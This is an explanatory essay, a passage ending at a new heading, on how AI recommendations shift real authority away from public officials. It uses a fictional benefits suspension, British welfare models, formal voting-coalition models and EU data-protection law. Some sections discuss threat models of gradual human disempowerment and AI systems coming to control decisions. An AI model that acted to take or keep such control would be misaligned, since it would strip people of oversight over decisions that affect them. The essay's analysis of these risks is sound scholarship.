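# AI Recommendations and Human Decision Authority in Public Policy

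## How an AI recommendation enters a public decision

An AI recommendation is an action, ranking, score or text that an AI system proposes to an official who makes the formal decision. Public bodies use AI recommendations to choose which benefit claims to check, where to send police patrols and which military targets to strike. The programs that produce them are called decision-support systems. They can inform or recommend but are not authorised to decide, so decisions made with them differ, at least in law, from solely automated decisions, in which no person has a meaningful part.

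Automation in government is older than current AI. American agencies first automated on a large scale during the Second World War, to manage military data, according to the Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*. In the 1990s, Australian developers wrote Split Up, a program for dividing property in divorces. Officials now receive more from such systems. A judge in one of China's "smart courts", for example, gets an automated analysis of the case file, a set of similar past rulings and a recommended outcome. The judge may still rule otherwise, but people who study these systems disagree about how much that freedom matters.

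### One claim, from data to letter

Karen Holt, a fictional care home worker, receives a monthly benefit that tops up her wages, paid by a fictional agency. Her employer pays her every four weeks, so once a year two paydays fall in the same calendar month. This year it happens in October.

Each night the agency's system gathers Holt's claim form, her wage records from the tax office and her history of contact with staff. It totals income by calendar month because an analyst chose that window years before she applied, so her October income appears to have doubled. A four-week window would have shown nothing unusual. That analyst was the first person who could have changed her result.

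A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories based on past examples, then compares her file with old claims that staff marked as sound or fraudulent. It returns 0.81, an estimated 81 per cent probability that something is wrong. The team that chose the old claims could also have changed the result by choosing different ones. If earlier investigators spent most of their time on people with irregular pay, the examples will make irregular pay look suspicious.

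A short rule turns the number into a proposal. Above 0.70, the proposal is to suspend payment until the claimant sends evidence; between 0.50 and 0.70, it is to telephone her; and below 0.50, it is to pay. A manager in the fraud unit chose these thresholds. If he had set the upper one at 0.85, Holt would have received a phone call, which would probably have settled the matter.

Tom Reid, the officer who gets the file, has sixty flagged claims to clear in a seven-hour day, which gives him seven minutes for each. He sees a score of 0.81 in red, the words "suspend payment" and three reasons, the first of them a sharp rise in income. The payslips that would explain the rise are in a different system, which takes four minutes to open. He can accept the recommendation with one click, but to override it he must write a justification and get his team leader's agreement. The screen's designers could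 have included the payslips and made accepting and overriding equally easy.

Reid's click serves as his signature, so legally he has suspended the payment. He is also the first person in the chain who could have changed Holt's outcome without changing anyone else's, and opening the payslips would have been enough to do it.

Two days later Holt opens a letter from the agency saying it has reviewed her claim and stopped her money. She finds no mention of a score or a model. She can appeal, and a second officer who had the payslips would restore the payment, some weeks late. If she does not appeal, the suspension stands and her case goes into next year's training examples as a fraud that the model detected.

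Much of this has a real counterpart in Britain. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, and offers new claimants an advance while they wait for their first payment. Since about 2022 it has used a model that scores requests for advances and flags those above a threshold for staff to review, according to *Good decision making* in the barristers' magazine Counsel. DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes one important difference from Holt's case. The employee who gets a flagged request sees no risk rating, and so can hardly defer to it. The employee also does not know that the model sent the request, because the department mixes in requests from a control group.

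The department describes this human decision as the "ultimate safeguard". But it also compares flagged requests with others "that are approved automatically", so the safeguard covers only requests that the model or another fraud control has flagged. This gives the model agenda control, the power to set which options people consider and in what order.

By DWP's measure, the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk, in a scheme that paid out 1.4 million advances in 2024/25. Most of the people it flags could still be innocent. Suppose a random check would find fraud in 2 requests out of 100. Fraud would then appear in 6 of every 100 requests the model flagged, and an official who refused all 100 would be wrong 94 times. This is why it matters so much whether anybody checks the payslips.

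Even careful human review cannot remove some effects of an AI recommendation. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while staff rejected flagged requests from both groups at equivalent rates. A larger share of non-UK nationals were therefore checked and then cleared. The delay was short (a median of one day for approved requests), and the department said it would retrain the model. But the reviewing officials could not have removed the difference, because it arose before they saw the requests.

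### Design, tactical and ethical recommendations

Reid's screen showed a tactical recommendation, which was to act on a particular claim immediately under existing rules. Tactical recommendations name a target, a patrol or an inspection. In November 2026, DWP was testing a model to pick which Universal Credit claims its staff should review, as IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The strike options that the Maven system suggests to American forces are also tactical recommendations.

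A design recommendation proposes a rule, a plan or a budget. A draft regulation would be a large example. A modest current example, from the Independent Media Institute's survey, is Amica, a government-backed platform that suggests how a separating couple might split their assets, based on past cases and the couple's finances.

An ethical recommendation proposes who should have priority or which harm is acceptable. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to predict, from the wording of claimants' online messages, which ones may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer those sooner (DWP, *Urgent Journal Messages*). Claimants send about two million messages a month, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025).

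The kinds of recommendation differ in how an official could find out that the advice was bad. An inspector knows within days whether an inspection found anything. A budget may take years to show its effects, and nobody sees what the rejected budget would have done. Advice about priorities is even harder to judge. Staff can learn that a message was less urgent than it looked, but no later evidence will show how long everyone else should have waited because of it.

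In practice, a single recommendation can also combine these types. The advice to suspend Holt's payment was tactical, but the 0.70 behind it reflected a judgement about how many honest people may lose a month's money so that the agency can catch one dishonest person. Reid never saw that judgement as a choice. Official wording can further obscure how AI is used. On 22 October 2026, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the government answered that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". News of the trial to select claims for review came four weeks later. Both can be true because a review is not a fraud investigation, but the two may seem the same to a claimant who has to produce her bank statements.

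### Formal and practical authority

Reid had the right to refuse the recommendation but very little time to do so. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) model roughly this position in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Real authority in their sense lies with the source of the judgement that settles the matter.

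In their model a superior has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate investigates and proposes one. The superior learns enough to judge for herself with probability $E$, at a cost $g(E)$ that climbs ever more steeply. The subordinate finds something to propose with probability $e$. An informed superior picks her own favourite project, worth $B$ to her. An uninformed one accepts the proposal, because choosing blind could be much worse, and gets $\alpha B$ on average, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the two parties' aims agree. Her expected payoff is

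$$u = E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

and practical authority passes to the subordinate with probability $(1-E)\,e$.

If a decision-support system takes the subordinate's place, $e$ is 1, because the system always has a proposal. If Reid has time to look into one case in ten himself, $E$ is 0.1, and the system's proposals determine the outcome of the other nine, even though it has no formal authority. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift authority downwards in this way, and both are usually common in a benefits office.

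The superior who rubber-stamps is behaving sensibly, given what she knows, and she loses little by it if $\alpha$ is close to 1. But Reid cannot tell from his screen what $\alpha$ is. Because software has no interests of its own, as a human subordinate would, $\alpha$ must here describe the gap between what the software's designers built it to find (money to recover, say) and what the official ought to care about, which includes paying people like Holt on time.

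Heavy workloads and other pressures can keep officials from using their formal power to override a recommendation. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the authority to change the category. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, too many cases, too little training and vague guidelines held advisers back, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Even an official with ample time and a tolerant manager may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it.

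The difference between the two sorts of authority has legal consequences. Since 5 February 2026, people in the UK who are subject to a significant decision made by a public body through solely automated means have had specific rights to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome, and that the public authority remains legally responsible for such decisions. Meaningful human involvement is review by a person who has the power, information and time to reach a different result. Reid had the power on paper, but opening the payslips would have left him only three minutes. Holt could not tell from her letter whether the decision was solely automated,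 so she did not know which rights she had.

### In, on and over the loop

Most official promises about AI describe people's roles in relation to a loop. Reid is a human in the loop because no suspension takes effect until a person approves it. If the agency let the system suspend payments by itself while Reid watched a dashboard and reversed the ones that looked wrong, he would be a human on the loop. The manager who chose 0.70 and reads the monthly totals is over the loop, which Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) use in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* to mean setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. They say that people in the loop drift into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, people on it lose their vigilance, and people over it can handle any number of cases but notice harm to an individual late. They recommend combining the positions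 according to the stakes.

Terms for human oversight are not used consistently, so a promise of "a human in the loop" needs careful reading. Singapore's official guidance, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) sets out the European terms of 2019, in which a human in command has ultimate authority and a human in the loop gives real-time feedback that guides or corrects the system. Giving such feedback is a looser requirement than approving every decision.

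A sharper disagreement concerns whether approving every decision counts as oversight at all. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a taxonomy by the researchers Baum and Laux, in which a person in the loop is someone the process needs to produce any output, while a person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. On this account, only correction is oversight. Reid's click would then be part of the process for suspending payments, and if he clicks as a matter of routine, he oversees nothing. That seems right about the click, but a person in Reid's position could still do both jobs. If he had opened the payslips and refused to approve the decision, he would have been correcting the process that needed his approval.

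### Where opinion divides

Four views dominate the debate. The first is that recommendations take over the decision. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a 2026 paper on policing, argues that general-purpose AI automates the official's analysis, so an agency can save time or review carefully but not both. The second is that a human must decide. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from the French data protection authority CNIL, says software should at most advise when a choice involves ethics or social context. The third is that human review excuses bad systems. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) puts this most bluntly, arguing that talk of a "human in the loop" implies a safety that the systems don't have. The fourth, held by the systems' defenders, is that AI advice improves government. DWP defends its Advances model on these grounds,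 saying that staff find more fraud and most honest claimants avoid a check.

These views differ on facts as well as principles. One factual question is whether officials in Reid's position check the advice and catch its mistakes when they do. If they mostly do, the case for requiring a human is strong. If they do not, a better screen might help, or it might only make a bad recommendation more persuasive. Somebody also has to explain the suspension to Holt and answer for it, and it is not clear that Reid, who never learned how the system arrived at 0.81, can do either. Another question is what has happened in military targeting and policymaking, where officials have relied on such advice and an appeal may come too late to repair the result.

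## The view that recommendations take over the decision

Tom Reid could have refused the recommendation to suspend Karen Holt's benefit. People who think that recommendations take over decisions do not deny this. They predict that officials like him will refuse less and less often, until they no longer know when they should. The argument has five steps:

1. The system's advice is faster than an official's own work and usually right.
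2. An official who departs from the advice must justify doing so. An official who follows it need not.
3. So officials with many cases and a wish to avoid blame will follow the advice, sometimes against their own judgement.
4. People who stop exercising a judgement lose the skill, and with it the ability to recognise bad advice.
5. So officials keep the right to decide, while the system's output settles what happens.

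A little algebra shows how much depends on the need for a justification. Suppose Reid has opened Holt's payslips and puts the probability that the recommendation is wrong at $q$. If he follows a wrong recommendation, he can expect some blame, $F$. If he overrides a right one, he can expect blame $O$. Writing the justification and persuading his team leader costs him $c$ either way. He gains by overriding only if $qF > (1-q)O + c$, which means

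$$q > \frac{O + c}{O + F}$$

If both mistakes bring equal blame and there is no paperwork, he overrides whenever he is more than 50 per cent sure that the claimant is honest. If paying a fraudster would bring him four times as much blame as suspending an honest claimant, and the paperwork is half as bad for him as the smaller blame, he has to be more than 90 per cent sure. If the burden of paperwork, $c$, is at least as large as the blame for suspending an honest claimant, $F$, he never overrides, however sure he is. $F$ may well be small, since he did what the system proposed and Holt may never appeal. It is larger for an official who would feel guilty about wrongly suspending Holt, so the argument applies best to officials who are tired or frightened.

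In Aghion and Tirole's account, a superior accepts a proposal because she has not learned enough to judge it. Reid's case goes further, because Reid has looked at the evidence and signs despite disagreeing with the recommendation.

### Fifty years of the argument

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made an early version of the case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985) reports that he designed the first computerised banking system before joining MIT in the 1960s. He then wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and people's reaction to it moved him to write the book.

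Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes his book as saying that deciding is computation, which can be programmed, whereas choosing takes judgement, which can include emotion and other things outside mathematics. He concluded that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. In Holt's case, the fraud manager made a choice when he set the threshold at 0.70, and the software only calculated which side of it she fell on. On this account, people lose authority over the decision when an office treats the whole sequence as computation and nobody remembers that a person chose the threshold.

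Weizenbaum also described how an organisation comes to depend on a program. It brings in the program to help its staff with analysis, and programmers patch it for years and then leave. Eventually nobody understands the whole program, but the organisation can't do without it. This can be blamed on bad management only where a manager is able to learn the basis of the program's output. In those cases, a competent manager would learn it and stay willing to override the program.

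Weizenbaum's objection rests on what computers lack. Forty years later, Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* accepted that algorithms might produce better outcomes than officials do, but asked whether the resulting decisions would still be legitimate, meaning whether the state could rightly impose them. By "algocracy" he means a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so structure and constrain what people in the system can do. He uses the word neutrally and does not mean that machines seize power. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algocratic systems limits both, which threatens legitimacy even when the results are good.

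Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an illustration. Software there puts each item wherever a shelf has room, which places unrelated products side by side but wastes less space than sorting by type. Workers know the purpose of this arrangement, but they cannot find anything without the route the software plots for them. Danaher fears the same could happen with public decisions, as agencies adopt systems that are easy to understand, keep them because they perform well, and add others until nobody can understand the result.

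He doubts that human review would help. Some systems can't be explained in ordinary language. Others make sense only to experts, whom citizens and courts would then have to trust. Giving every citizen an AI assistant might not help either, and he uses chess to show why. When he wrote, teams of humans and computers played the best chess, and top-ranked players made poor partners because they second-guessed the machine too often. An official who wanted the best results might therefore do well to stop using her own judgement. Chess engines have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, so the example is now stronger evidence against the hope that partnership will keep people thinking.

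Even so, Danaher does not want governments to dismantle the systems. He notes that an understaffed revenue agency could use algorithms to find tax evasion its staff would miss, and that carefully built software might show less bias than people do. He treats the lost participation as a real drawback to weigh against those gains.

*The Age of AI* (2021), by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, applies the problem to heads of government. One of its main examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and won with sacrifices that human masters would have avoided. Its opponents could see that the moves worked before anyone could explain why. The book then describes a hypothetical AI system that advises a commander-in-chief to sacrifice some citizens to save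 a larger number, and raises the question of what basis the commander would have for refusing. This scenario adds the difficulty of refusing advice from a source with a better record than one's own. Reid could have found the mistake in Holt's file by opening the payslips in another program, but a president may have no comparable records to check.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt that institutions will notice and correct the problem described so far in individual officials. Governments attend to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. As AI takes over that work, governments need citizens less, which weakens a pressure that has kept institutions roughly in line with what people want. Competition also puts any institution that holds back from using AI at a disadvantage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*,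 one reader's rough notes on the paper, highlights its parallel point that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, a constraint that ends once AI makes human labour obsolete.

These claims are much larger than any about a benefits office, and they need more assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The five-step argument does not need that assumption, because Reid's incentives would be the same even if his classifier did not change for twenty years.

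### Counting coalitions

In April 2026 RAND, an American policy research organisation, published *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), which tries to make this worry measurable. The report studies people's capacity to make decisions together. *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a Christian commentary on the report in The Washington Stand, paraphrases this "collective human agency" as the capacity to make consequential choices about shared resources, institutions and the social environment.

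The mathematics comes from social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' preferences into a common decision. The central concept here is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it being decisive. Decisive coalitions have long been used to prove Arrow's theorem, a result about which procedures can derive a collective ordering of alternatives from individual preferences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). A standard proof shows that, under Arrow's conditions, any decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller decisive coalition, so a single person must decide everything.

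Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics for decisive coalitions: how they are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and to what extent they are made up of humans or AI systems.

Suppose Reid's agency has a panel of five people, A to E, which sets thresholds such as the 0.70 by majority vote. Settling a question takes the votes of any three members. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the panel has ten minimal decisive coalitions, all made up entirely of humans.

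Now suppose that D and E always vote as a decision-support system recommends. In effect, the system has two votes, and A, B and C have one each. A majority requires three votes, so there are four minimal decisive coalitions: the system with A, the system with B, the system with C, and A, B and C together. If C also starts following the system, the system has three votes and is the only member of the one remaining minimal decisive coalition.

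The table also gives a rough measure of influence, which is how often the system's preferred option would win a two-option vote if every member who does not follow the system tossed a coin.

| Members who always follow the system | Minimal decisive coalitions | Their size | How many include the system | How often its option wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 69% |
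| 2 | 4 | three of 2, one of 3 | 3 | 88% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The first follower changes the composition of the coalitions but not their number or size, so an auditor who looked at only one metric could miss the start of the process. The second follower gives the system far more than two-fifths of the influence, because A, B and C can outvote it only by voting together.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways human agency erodes. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in the decision. If the agency cut the panel to three, any two members could settle a question and only three minimal coalitions would remain. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the work, Boudreaux says that AIs "effectively become members of the deciding groups". This fits D and E's panel well, although the system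 has no seat. The third way is agenda control. If the system removed an option, the panel would never vote on it, and a count over the remaining options would still show ten human coalitions.

Some cases could be assigned to either route. The Washington Stand counts a bank's automated loan decision as disenfranchisement "even if a human signature still appears on the form", but it could equally be called enfranchisement of the software. The label matters less than the assumption behind both, that somebody has found out how the person who signs behaves. Formally, D and E have the same votes as before, and counting seats would still give ten coalitions.

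### The end state and its limits

The process ends, in Moon and Boudreaux's words, in "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". The panel with three followers has reached that point on the small range of matters it decides. But the definition does not require the coalition to consist of AI, so a human dictator would also satisfy it. So would a five-member panel that could act only by unanimous vote, because its only minimal decisive coalition would be all five members, even though people usually require unanimity to stop power from concentrating. The composition metric is needed to distinguish these cases.

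The composition of a coalition can also mislead. If the system's advice to the panel only reflects settings that the fraud manager chose, the coalition of one is really the manager. Danaher considers this objection and replies that a system can become too complex for its builders to understand, and that handing authority to a small technical group is itself a problem for legitimacy. Both replies seem right, but the second changes the conclusion, because it gives the authority to people rather than to the system. Reid had lost authority mostly to the colleagues who built the system and chose its settings. "The machine decides" describes that poorly, and the phrase is harmful if it leads Holt to believe that nobody chose the threshold.

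Another difficulty is that deference comes in degrees. Suppose that all five panel members follow the system in four cases out of five and toss a coin in the fifth. Each then votes for the recommended option 90 per cent of the time, and that option wins a majority in 99 cases out of 100. Yet no member always follows the system, so counting only those who always do would still give ten human coalitions and no sign of a problem.

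The same voting record could come from five diligent people. If the system is right nine times in ten and every member independently checks every case and gets the answer right, each of them will agree with it 90 per cent of the time. Researchers cannot distinguish that panel from the lazy one by counting coalitions or overrides alone. They need cases in which they know that the advice is wrong. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises a related problem, that measures of AI adoption often fail to separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. It notes that people who have AI write all their code, for example, have not necessarily lost any power that matters. It suggests adding interviews and other social science to the numbers.

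Boudreaux would track things that are more practical than the formal metrics: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. He cares most about the trend, because each step in delegation may be sensible by itself. When he gave the interview in June 2026, RAND was still developing what he calls "agency audits", which would assess how a new model might affect human decision-making.

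Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as military applications. Whether a panel meets such a minimum depends on how an inspector counts. The panel with three followers would pass any test based on seats, because five humans sit on it.

### How well the premises hold

The claim that the advice is usually right can mean that the system predicts better than the alternatives or that most of its flags are correct. Danaher cites research showing that algorithms predict better than human experts in certain fields. But a system can beat the alternatives and still be wrong in most of the cases it flags, as the arithmetic on the Department for Work and Pensions' model for benefit advances showed. Such errors don't restore Reid's authority. He sees a red 0.81 and no error rate, so he is swayed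 by his belief that the system is usually right, and that belief is enough to displace his judgment even if it is false.

Displacement would be more harmful if the advice is poor, because officials would be replacing their own judgement with something worse. If the advice is good, claimants may benefit, and the objection has to rest on Danaher's requirement that people be able to take part in and understand the decisions that bind them. Someone who cares only about outcomes would not share that objection.

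The rule that only dissenters must justify themselves is the easiest premise to remove, because people wrote it and can change it. An agency could also require a reason for accepting a recommendation, or require no reason for either choice. Or it could withhold the score from its reviewers, as the department does with benefit advances. But changing the written rule may not be enough. The local managers in Poland's job centres who discouraged overrides did so because they feared scrutiny. This made it harder to disagree, which raises $O$ in the inequality above whatever happens to $c$.

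The loss of skill has the most theory behind it and the least direct evidence from government. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models two variables, a person's capability and the share of work they delegate to AI. Park, Kim and Han calibrated the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, and found a critical threshold of capability. The model assumes that disuse causes forgetting, so it is not evidence that this happens. It suggests that the decline could be slow for years and then hard to reverse.

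MIT describes an economic model in which people who can get good answers from AI put less effort into learning. Because individual learning replenishes the knowledge a community shares, that knowledge shrinks. In the model, moderately accurate AI can still leave everyone better off, but very accurate AI does net harm, and the decline can reach a tipping point if shared knowledge falls below a certain level. If something similar holds in public offices, better advice would strengthen both the first premise and the fourth, so an agency could not fix the problem by buying a better system.

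There is less evidence from actual users. *I started with a workplace question* reports a survey in which daily users of AI described the most deference to its outputs and the most difficulty doing tasks independently. The answers are self-reported, and the causation could run the other way, since people who find a task hard have more reason to ask for help every day. Boudreaux offers himself as a counterexample, since he can now write apps and build simulations that he never expected to manage. But he also sets out his own ideas before he consults a model, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

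An office may lose the skill even if no individual officer forgets it. Reid might have learned to read irregular payslips before the software arrived and could keep that knowledge until he retires. His successor, who has only seen scores, would never have learned it. Testing the serving officers would reveal little decline until most of the older ones had left.

### The comparison with human advisers

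The most serious objection is that none of this is new. Ministers have always signed papers that they could not have written themselves. Large governments work through this kind of delegation, and a minister who loses confidence in an adviser can take the authority back.

Danaher responds to the objection that public decision-making already involves deference to experts. He accepts this, but calls such deference a compromise that people should overcome if they can, and adds that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and citizens. This is a weak defence of the displacement argument, because he concedes that algorithms worsen an old problem without creating a new one.

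A better reply is that a minister can question human advisers and dismiss them. She can ask what they left out, watch them hesitate, and get a second opinion from one of their critics. Reid sees three reasons on a screen and cannot ask for more. The contrast is less sharp with current language models, which will answer as many questions as an official asks, though their answers may not describe what produced the recommendation. As for dismissal, a government can cancel a software contract more easily than it can remove a senior civil servant, who has employment rights.

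Despite these points, the panel example suggests a difference between AI systems and human advisers, which is that far more officials can defer to the same system. Suppose each of the five members defers completely, but to a different human aide. There are still ten minimal decisive coalitions, now made up of aides, and the other aides can outvote a bad one. The number of coalitions fell earlier because several members deferred to the same source. A single trusted courtier could have had the same effect, but a courtier can advise only so many people. One AI system can advise every benefits officer in a country at once and make the same mistake about four-weekly pay in every office. Buying systems from several suppliers would help if their mistakes were independent, although the coalitions would then be made up of systems rather than people.

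A government's ability to reverse such an arrangement depends on how much capacity for human decision-making remains. Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state could be permanent: AI systems in control would have to hand power back, people might have lost the expertise to use it, and removing systems from many connected processes would be costly and complex. The first reason assumes that AI systems already have control, so it cannot explain how a government that can still cancel the contract would become unable to reverse the arrangement. The other two apply to ordinary agencies. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary staff and institutional knowledge.

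If an agency uses software to cover for staff it can no longer afford, it keeps the legal right to switch the software off, but it would have to find the money and trained people before it could do so. The American tax agency, the IRS, is the kind of understaffed body that Danaher had in mind. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, later laws took away or blocked about two-thirds of the extra money that Congress had granted the agency in the Inflation Reduction Act, leaving about $25.9 billion. The president's budget for 2026 proposed removing a further $16.5 billion and cutting annual funding by about 20 per cent. Meanwhile, officials continued to cite AI as a way to become more efficient.

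## The view that a human must decide, and the rules that require it

A person can accept the whole displacement argument and conclude that the law should stop the displacement it describes. On this view, an identifiable official must make any decision that seriously affects someone, whatever the software recommends. Legislators in Europe and North America have adopted versions of this idea, but their rules differ a good deal in what they would have done for Karen Holt, whose benefit Tom Reid suspended with one click.

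### Why a person should decide

One argument for requiring a human decision is that it protects dignity. Thomas Helbing, in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, explains that the European rule on automated decisions protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". Holt's score was high because her records resembled those of people whom earlier investigators had marked as dishonest. According to the dignity argument, the state owes her a person who considers whether she herself is dishonest, even if the score is accurate. Many people seem to share the worry. In *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), cites a survey in which 91 per cent of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. A survey can't show that a practice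 violates anyone's dignity, but it is relevant to whether people will accept the results.

A related reason for requiring a human decision is that a human can attend to the individual case. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and criticizes them, but it sets out the reasoning behind them fairly. Judges, social workers and benefits officers have to treat everyone alike by following rules, but also respond to people whose circumstances the rules don't fit. Software applies rules consistently but cannot adapt to a situation that nobody anticipated. Holt's four-weekly pay is a slightly weak example, because an analyst who noticed the problem could correct the income window for every claimant at once. A human is harder to replace when the relevant fact has no field on the form, as when a claimant's income might have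 risen because her sister's wages went into her account while the sister was in hospital.

Supporters also expect reviewers to catch errors. Suppose again that 6 of every 100 people whom a model flags have committed fraud. An official who refuses all 100 wrongly refuses 94 honest claimants. A reviewer who recognises nine out of ten honest claimants wrongly refuses only about 9, and the agency loses little as long as she also refuses the 6 who committed fraud. If she recognises none of the honest claimants, all 94 are still refused, and the agency has the added expense of her salary.

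The last reason is that somebody should answer for the decision. Its best-known statement comes from the computer industry: a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, attributes this maxim to "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but gives no title, author or page for the manual, so the article is weak evidence of the maxim's origin.

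The maxim's conclusion also depends on the premise that nobody else can be accountable for what a computer decides. That is doubtful, since an agency could hold the fraud manager responsible for everything that follows from his threshold of 0.70. Supporters can reply that an official who signs is at least easy to find. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, thinks that when accountability is spread across a whole organisation, often nobody is accountable. Read literally, though, the maxim only forbids a computer to decide, so a computer could recommend every suspension in the country without violating it.

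These reasons support different rules. Anyone who cares only about errors should accept whatever reduces them, including a good appeal system, and drop human review if reviewers make the results worse. People who care about dignity would keep the reviewer anyway and would want the review to happen before a payment stops, because a claimant who meets a human only after complaining has already been through the treatment they object to. Legislators have seldom chosen between these aims. Some of their rules require human review before the decision, others require it afterward, and a few mainly regulate the software.

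### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), interpreted this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

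An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. The last exception matters most for public agencies. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose that legislators may authorise. A European parliament could therefore let Holt's agency suspend payments without involving Reid. Holt would have to be able to obtain human intervention, give her side and challenge the decision, but this could all happen after her payments had stopped. People often treat Article 22 as the model of a human-in-the-loop rule, but it would not require a human to take part in this decision before it took effect.

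The article also does not define how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In 2019 the ICO summarised its own guidance on this question and that of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Under this guidance, reviewers must check the recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. They must also weigh it up, interpret it, and have the "authority and competence" to go against it.

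If a reviewer falls short of this standard, the decision still counts as solely automated, and the agency has broken the law unless an exception applies. The GDPR also makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply. But in practice, nobody asks them to do so until someone suspects that the review was nominal, and the letter Holt received gave her no reason to suspect that.

### When a score is already a decision

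The case that reached the Court of Justice began when a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that rates people's creditworthiness. OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act, and OQ went to court.

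Any supplier of decision-support software would offer the same defence as SCHUFA. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected it in three steps. First, the term "decision" in the GDPR is broad enough to include the calculation of a probability. Second, SCHUFA calculated the probability automatically. Third, the German court had found that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low, so the score itself significantly affected the consumer. The Court therefore held that producing a score is an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit.

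The Court also worried that if only the bank counted as the decision-maker, OQ might not get an explanation from either company. The bank generally had none to give, and SCHUFA, which could have explained the score, would not have counted as the decision-maker.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court looked for real authority and attached legal duties to it. It relied on the pattern of refusals and did not examine how carefully anyone at the bank had thought about OQ. This test is easier to apply than one about a reviewer's state of mind, because a regulator can count refusals. But it has the same problem that arose with the five-member panel, since diligent reviewers would also follow an excellent score in almost all cases.

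It is unclear how far the ruling extends. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that it was far from obvious that a SCHUFA score was a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The Court set no figure, so a score that settles 80 per cent of cases may or may not play a determining role. The case also involved two organisations, whereas Holt's agency calculates her score itself and could explain it to her, so the gap that troubled the Court would not arise. The Court's broad reading of "decision" would still fit her case, and I expect a claimant's lawyer would rely on it, but the outcome is hard to predict.

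### The British change from prohibition to safeguards

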